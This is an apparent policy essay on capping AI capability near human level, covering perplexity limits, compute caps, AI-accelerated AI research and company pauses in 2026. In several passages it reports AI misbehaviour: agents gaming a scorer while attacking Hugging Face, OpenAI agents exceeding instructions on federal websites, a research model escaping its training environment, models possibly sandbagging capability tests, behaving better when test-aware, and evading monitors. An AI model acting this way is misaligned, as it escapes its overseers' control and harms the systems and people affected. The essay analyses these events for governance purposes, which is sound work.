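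A capability ceiling is harder to enforce on models with open weights, which anyone can download. If regulators discover that a permitted model is too capable, they can order the company to stop running it, but they can't delete every downloaded copy. People can also keep improving those copies with new post-training methods, so a model that was safely below the ceiling at release could exceed it years later.

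The effects of these improvements multiply. If better pretraining methods, post-training and longer reasoning each had the effect of three times as much computation, together they would have the effect of 27 times as much. A regulator who limited only one of them could easily miss most of the increase.

### Perplexity as a measure of ability

OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and so is closer to ability than computation is. Suppose a model predicts a sentence of four pieces and gives the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

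Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 is a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of 0.69. A lower value means the model predicts text better. Better algorithms, better data and more computation all lower perplexity, so a limit on it would not loosen just because pretraining had become more efficient.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use log-perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The post published OpenAI's own scores, though companies normally keep theirs secret. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Pachocki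 expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model reached a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. Developers who want a limit above that range therefore have little time to agree on one.

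These scores come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may partly be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI accepts that the set is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but points out that GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, scored much the same. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

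### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understand their models well enough. They would also need better ways of monitoring a model than reading its chain of thought. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit.

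A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, built on this and called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

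OpenAI's plan is a series of gates, and it would allow AI to go well past human level if developers met the conditions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the line. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, calls the plan a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. The plan isn't yet a ceiling, but that criticism seems too harsh, because a condition about monitoring could stop development for a long time if anybody enforced it.

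Perplexity is also a poor guide to how AI compares with people. Language models have long been better than people at guessing the next piece of text, even when they were much worse at nearly everything else. Pachocki had warned two months earlier, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that AI can become very dangerous without surpassing people at everything. Regulators would have to use other tests to decide which perplexity score corresponds to roughly human-level capability, and that score might change with each new post-training method.

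OpenAI would also let the limits rise as people become more capable. If that includes what people can do with AI's help, better AI would raise the limits meant to restrain it.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool and supported shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks. One is that it would not account for reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

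OpenAI's models are an example. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from accounts by 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
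| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Capability also varied among three versions of Claude Sonnet with losses of about 0.279, which scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its capability, not an upper bound.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much progress a limit on perplexity might still allow. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

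If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. That could still be very useful to somebody who needed the limit to work for only a few years. The limit would fail as a permanent ceiling, because 6.9 points a year adds up to about 35 points in five years, and only 22 points separate GPT-4o from o3 on Anthropic's similar index. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into post-training.

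A shared limit would also need a measure that is comparable between developers. The losses of Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be used to tell which model predicts text better, because each company used its own test data and units. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Models also divide text into pieces differently, which changes the loss.

Inspectors could probably solve much of this problem if they had access to the models. Ivanov tested all 19 models on the same text, written after their training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how they divide text into tokens. The result was nearly the same for code, web pages and a mixture. An inspector could run a similar test inside each company, using new text the developers had not seen.

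It would be harder to stop developers from making a model's perplexity look worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be extremely capable. Kaplan describes subtler methods, such as changing how training slows down near the end or adding a second objective that hurts prediction. A developer might do this without meaning to cheat, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. Developers have more reason not to deliberately lower a model's capability score, since they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

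Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would have a reason to train smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this, and a badly designed reward in even one of them could teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. The worry is reasonable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game a scorer.

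Anthropic's evidence on this point is suggestive. Automated tests scored four of its recent models for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The results improved as the pretrained models became larger and more capable:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10.
- Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.
- Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may be why it behaved better. Better pretraining also has a safety drawback, since it lets models do more without visible reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI monitors to improve along with the models.

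Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: ability after post-training, success at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. They would need to test unreleased models, which can be more capable than released ones. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and a ceiling that applied only to products would not have covered the internal model.

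Pachocki and Kaplan are each right about a weakness in the other's preferred measure. A capability test can show that a model is over the ceiling only after somebody has built it, and the model might deliberately do badly. Loss can be measured during training and remains useful even when models can answer every question on a test, but it misses most of what happens to the model afterwards. Regulators who wanted a ceiling would probably need both a limit on loss to stop a run in progress and capability tests to decide what happens to the finished model.

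### Where others would draw the line

Other proposals would base the ceiling on what an AI system can do, or set a compute cap so low that efficiency gains would take years to matter. The proposals differ greatly in how much human-level AI they would allow.

The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and also systems with listed "precursor" traits. Better algorithms don't loosen the ban, because it depends on the system itself rather than how it was made. But its test of matching people across a broad range of tasks would also cover much human-level AI, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the act would criminalise today's AI. A developer might answer that Fable 5.2 still fails Epoch AI's standard for office work, and a court would then have to decide what counts as a "broad range".

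The British bill's focus on abilities for escaping or defeating overseers fits the human-level arrangement better, since a skilled accountant or programmer doesn't need those abilities. But they may be hard to separate from useful ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to find holes in software, a skill that a company also wants in an AI system that protects its computers.

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre would regulate AI systems according to how they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that predicts protein shapes is very capable but neither autonomous nor general. Aguirre would allow systems like these with safeguards suited to their risks, but require much stronger evidence of safety from any system strong in all three properties.

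Human-level AI could continue under this plan mostly as specialised agents and general advisers. An AI employee that could do most office jobs alone would fall in the most restricted group. But a customer could easily turn a general adviser into an agent by writing a fairly short program that lets it use tools. To prevent this, developers would have to train models to be bad at long independent tasks, or control the tools that people connect to them.

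Aguirre backs this up with hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The training limit is more than ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, so it would not have stopped them. The running limit is also generous, since in theory it would allow ten million copies of a model with 100 billion weights to run at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Such a model needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. These limits might prevent a sudden jump to a vastly larger system, but they would not keep AI near human level by themselves.

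The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would set a much lower ceiling. Its 2025 draft of an international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training partly closes that leak. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. A hidden group of 16 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

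A developer couldn't train a new model like the leading ones of 2026 under these rules. If such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP now, training efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold before a developer could train one within the limit. That would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year, or less than two if it improved thirteenfold each year. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because efficiency gains would otherwise let developers train such models without exceeding the limit.

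MIRI's proposal has a margin because it limits computation to well below what developers currently need for the most capable AI. Supporters of governed human-level AI want people to keep building and using systems close to the ceiling, so they can't have the same margin. They would have to either revise the ceiling every few months, using tests of finished models as well as computation, or restrict research that lets developers get more capability from the same computation. These restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a new algorithm can be a few pages of text.

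## What happens when human-level AI does AI research

Restrictions on research would have to cover AI as well as people. A human-level model that a company legally uses for programming can also look for better ways to train models. If it finds one, the company can train a more capable successor under the same compute cap, and the successor can look for the next improvement. This had begun on a small scale by 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found algorithms that cut language model training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

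A fixed cap loosens even when only people do the research. With AI doing it too, the cap could loosen faster every year.

### When the loop accelerates

Forethought, a research group, models this loop by holding the number of chips constant and assuming that AI does all AI research. The amount of research labour then rises in step with software quality, which is how much capability developers get from the same chips. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

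The outcome depends on a number called r. This is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is by then twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

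2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
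| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

When r is above 1, the formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time, so it must break down at some point. It could still hold for long enough to produce superintelligence.

A capability ceiling could also fail when r is below 1. At 0.7, progress slows over time, but software still improves 32-fold, or five doublings, in about five years. Regulators therefore need to know how many doublings separate permitted models from dangerous ones, as well as whether progress is accelerating.

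### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's efficiency has improved about 2.51-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.36-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

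Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
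| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Eth and Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But most of the ranges include 1, so the published evidence can't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also points out that detailed records of software research over time are rare, and results from chess programs may not apply to language models.

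Costs have recently fallen much faster than Tadepalli's efficiency figure implies, by a factor of 13 per year according to Epoch AI. If efficiency gains explained the whole fall, r would be about 3. That is too high, because cheaper chips explain part of the fall and because counting only human staff leaves out the research AI now does.

Tadepalli thinks we can't tell from r alone whether progress will accelerate, because the usual calculation treats many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. For progress to accelerate in Tadepalli's model, AI must also learn new research tasks quickly enough. If it became extremely efficient at coding but couldn't choose which experiments to run, people would still have to choose them,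 which would slow the research. If it learned every task but became no more efficient, companies would have to spread the same chips over more work.

AI seems to be learning new tasks fast enough. METR found that the length of software tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this, Tadepalli estimates a score of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, on a scale where anything above 1 is sufficient. Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. The conditions on learning and efficiency both held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. That figure isn't the probability that progress will accelerate, because the simulations only sample the disagreement in the published data. Progress accelerated indefinitely in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

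### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, such as testing a new training method. If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour but no more chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually limits progress however much labour there is. The table shows an example where labour and computation start equally important and labour then increases tenfold.

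| σ | Research output with the same computation | Computation that returns output to its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 100% of the original |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 53% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10% |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No cut is enough |

The last row is implausible if taken to its extreme, because nobody can do useful AI research without any experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace computation. When they assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would imply that extra labour is almost useless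 without more experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially a problem for the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

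A training cap could ease this bottleneck. A company with 10²⁷ FLOP a year for research can run ten experiments of 10²⁶ FLOP each. If the law capped models at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips could run a hundred experiments at the largest permitted size. Regulators who lowered the cap without also limiting research computation would therefore make it easier to find improvements that work at that size.

### The evidence from 2026

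METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has already sped up AI research. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

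The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading of these figures, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. On its own, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

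For anyone hoping to keep AI at roughly human level, the most worrying finding is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This finding is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR, which saw the redacted material, acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

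Doubling the speed of overall AI progress would take much more than double the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from training compute. If experiments and labour matter equally and σ is 1, research labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Researchers have also used up easy improvements faster than before, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times as much labour today.

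If Cotra is right that AI labour has had this effect, chips can't be an absolute bottleneck yet. But the calculation assumes a value for σ that Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish. Cotra didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Anthropic's own figures are less informative. The Decoder reports that the company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate from 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR (2026)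 had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought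 they might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before and published with Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the document is about a single model. A threshold that counts expectations is useful for governing a feedback loop, since several further improvements may be under way by the time a company has clearly observed the acceleration.

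Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computation and organisational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

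The two companies may use AI differently, or Google DeepMind's research may have sped up during the autumn. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the October report because it came without a measurement. Regulators can't count on better measurements soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

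### Ways to cut the loop

Supporters of governed human-level AI want to keep using it in offices, hospitals and laboratories, so they would have to allow those uses while stopping it from improving its successors.

A government ban on companies using AI for AI research would be hard to enforce because much of this research is ordinary programming. An agent that speeds up a data-processing program may be helping a bank or helping to train a new model. Inspectors would have to read the agents' logs and know enough about each project to judge its purpose. They would also need a definition of AI-driven self-improvement, which Lorica identifies as an open question for regulators.

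Some of the necessary records already exist. Tadepalli describes a catalogue that divides Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task and records how much staff time each takes and how far AI has automated it. Only summary figures are public, but inspectors could demand a full catalogue like this from every company and compare it with the logs.

A partial ban would be less disruptive, but it would have to reserve a lot of work for people. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people perform limit total research output, even if AI labour on everything else is unlimited. Under the model's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, reserving half of the work for people would limit output to about six times what they could produce alone, and reserving a tenth would limit it to about 370 times. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the limits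 would be two and ten times.

Neither kind of ban would do much about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Rationing computation for experiments would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without understanding the research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, sees AI's dependence on large amounts of computation from a very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, because a company could describe experiments as customer service. Both may involve running a model many times. Each company might have to declare its large computing jobs and let inspectors rerun a random sample to check the declarations.

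The right size for the ration is very uncertain. In the earlier illustration, a tenfold increase in labour could require a cut of about half or of nine-tenths, depending on σ. If labour can easily replace experiments, no practical cut would be enough. A strict ration would also slow safety researchers who need experiments, and it would become less effective over time because better algorithms make every hidden chip more useful.

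Governments could instead license the research itself, as they license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A licence might permit work on reliability but forbid work on more efficient training, or require researchers to keep discoveries about efficient training secret. Inspectors would need to see research proposals, code, experimental results and unpublished findings, and to interview staff in private. Detecting people who work without a licence would be much harder. Carlsmith argues that algorithmic research is harder to monitor, verify or prevent than access to computation.

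Human-level AI would also make illegal research harder to detect. A project that once needed a large team might need only one person and a group of agents, leaving fewer colleagues who could report it.

Rationing is probably the best place to start, with a ban on using AI in the most important research tasks at companies that inspectors already visit. The inspectors would need a lot of access. Even with Anthropic's internal data on training compute, benchmark scores and AI use, METR could only guess at AI's share of the acceleration. An inspector would need better evidence than that to prove a violation in court.

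### Whether safety work would gain as much

Cutting AI out of research would be a serious loss, because the same labour could make AI safer. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and slow, and thinks AI could help a great deal. This is the main reason for wanting to spend time in the sweet spot. But safety research takes time even if AI does most of the work, and if capabilities advance too quickly, there may not be enough time for it before the next, more dangerous models arrive.

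Capability research will probably gain more from AI than safety research will. An agent can try a new training method, measure whether the model's score improved, and repeat this thousands of times. No comparable score shows whether a model is hiding bad motives. An agent trained on human reviewers' judgements might learn to make its safety research more convincing rather than more accurate. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from well-specified tasks and is weaker for work without clear answers.

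Some safety work has clear answers. Agents can search a sandbox for holes, try to get planted violations past a monitor, or prove that a program never grants access to the wrong user. AI is therefore likely to speed up work on control more than alignment. This helps an arrangement that relies mostly on control, but it is less helpful to people who want reliable alignment before they allow more capable AI.

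If AI is less productive at safety research than at capability research, developers could compensate by assigning more AI labour to safety. Suppose a unit of AI labour produces ten units of progress in capability research but three in safety research. For both to advance equally, a developer would have to devote 77% of its AI labour to safety. Outsiders can't tell how close any company comes to such a split. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capability and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

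An effective ceiling on AI capability would make it less important how fast safety research moves relative to capability research. If capability stayed fixed, even slow progress on safety would widen the safety margin each year. Without a ceiling, even a tenfold gain in safety research might not keep pace with capability.

Safety work is hard to exempt from the restrictions. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, so a company could describe much of its capability work as safety work. Carlsmith also expects trouble with any international agreement that allows safety research to continue and later permits more capable systems, because countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to check one another's claims. Inspectors could enforce the exemption most easily if it covered only testing and guarding existing models.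 But it would then exclude research into safer ways of training new models, which developers probably need most before they can go past the ceiling.

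## Pressures on the people and states that run the controls

Even well-designed controls depend on people who often have short-term reasons to abandon them. A company has to hold back a model that customers want, and a government has to respect a limit that a rival may be breaking.

### Stopping when AI is most valuable

Michael Dickens, who wants a pause in AI development as soon as possible, argued in July 2026 that pausing at human level would be harder than pausing earlier. People who prefer to wait usually say that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then, and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens replies that such AI will be worth so much money that companies will lobby intensely against stopping. He adds that it will probably have changed the economy in ways nobody can foresee, so a plan made today may no longer work by then.

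Dickens doubts that the leading developers would judge the risk rationally. Some people want responsible companies to build a lead and then use it for safety work at the last moment, when AI can help most. But a company would certainly lose profit by pausing, while the catastrophe it hoped to avoid might never happen, or a competitor might cause it anyway. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe would destroy it, and a pause would cost it $50 billion. If the pause removed all the risk, it would be worthwhile for the company at any risk above 5%. If rivals would still cause the same catastrophe four times out of five, the pause would remove only a fifth of the risk, and the threshold would rise to 25%. Executives also have a strong motive to persuade themselves that the risk is small.

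Dickens counters that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs, which might create enough political will to outweigh the financial incentives. This seems plausible, but it may not do much to support a ceiling at human level. That ceiling would permit the systems that had taken the jobs, so angry workers might demand a much lower one, or compensation and no ceiling at all. Mass unemployment would also come only after businesses had reorganised around AI, when stopping would be most disruptive.

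### What companies did in 2026

AI companies have voluntarily slowed down several times, so they can resist commercial pressure at least sometimes. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted training of its latest models in September 2026, the second such halt in three months. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed.

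TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the halt to a separate incident on 20 September, in which an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, within a week of announcing the pause. It had first cut off internet access during training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so a company's confidence in its safeguards is evidently a fairly weak condition for restarting.

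OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Holding the model back was a commercial sacrifice, though OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

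Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

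The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though the group suspects its model slightly understates the effect. The delay matters little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, so their estimates aren't independent of Lifland's.

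| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

During a wait, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he judged that Anthropic was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

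In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argues that good practices spread because competitors copy whatever attracts the best staff. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's worries did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market flotation.

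Investors did not punish Anthropic for the training delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. This is mildly encouraging, but a permanent ceiling would cost the company far more than the delay, which investors may have expected, as Lifland did, to cost very little.

The treatment of employees who raise concerns is harder to assess. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he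 was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The three researchers also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, that would matter whatever the reason for the firings, because tips expose more fraud than any formal check, and most tips come from employees.

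In November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to speed up its own research.

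Many employees want governments, rather than their companies, to decide whether to slow down. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for joint action by the companies and for government measures that change their incentives. A company loses much less by obeying a rule that binds all its competitors than by slowing down alone.

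### Trust, dependence and lost influence

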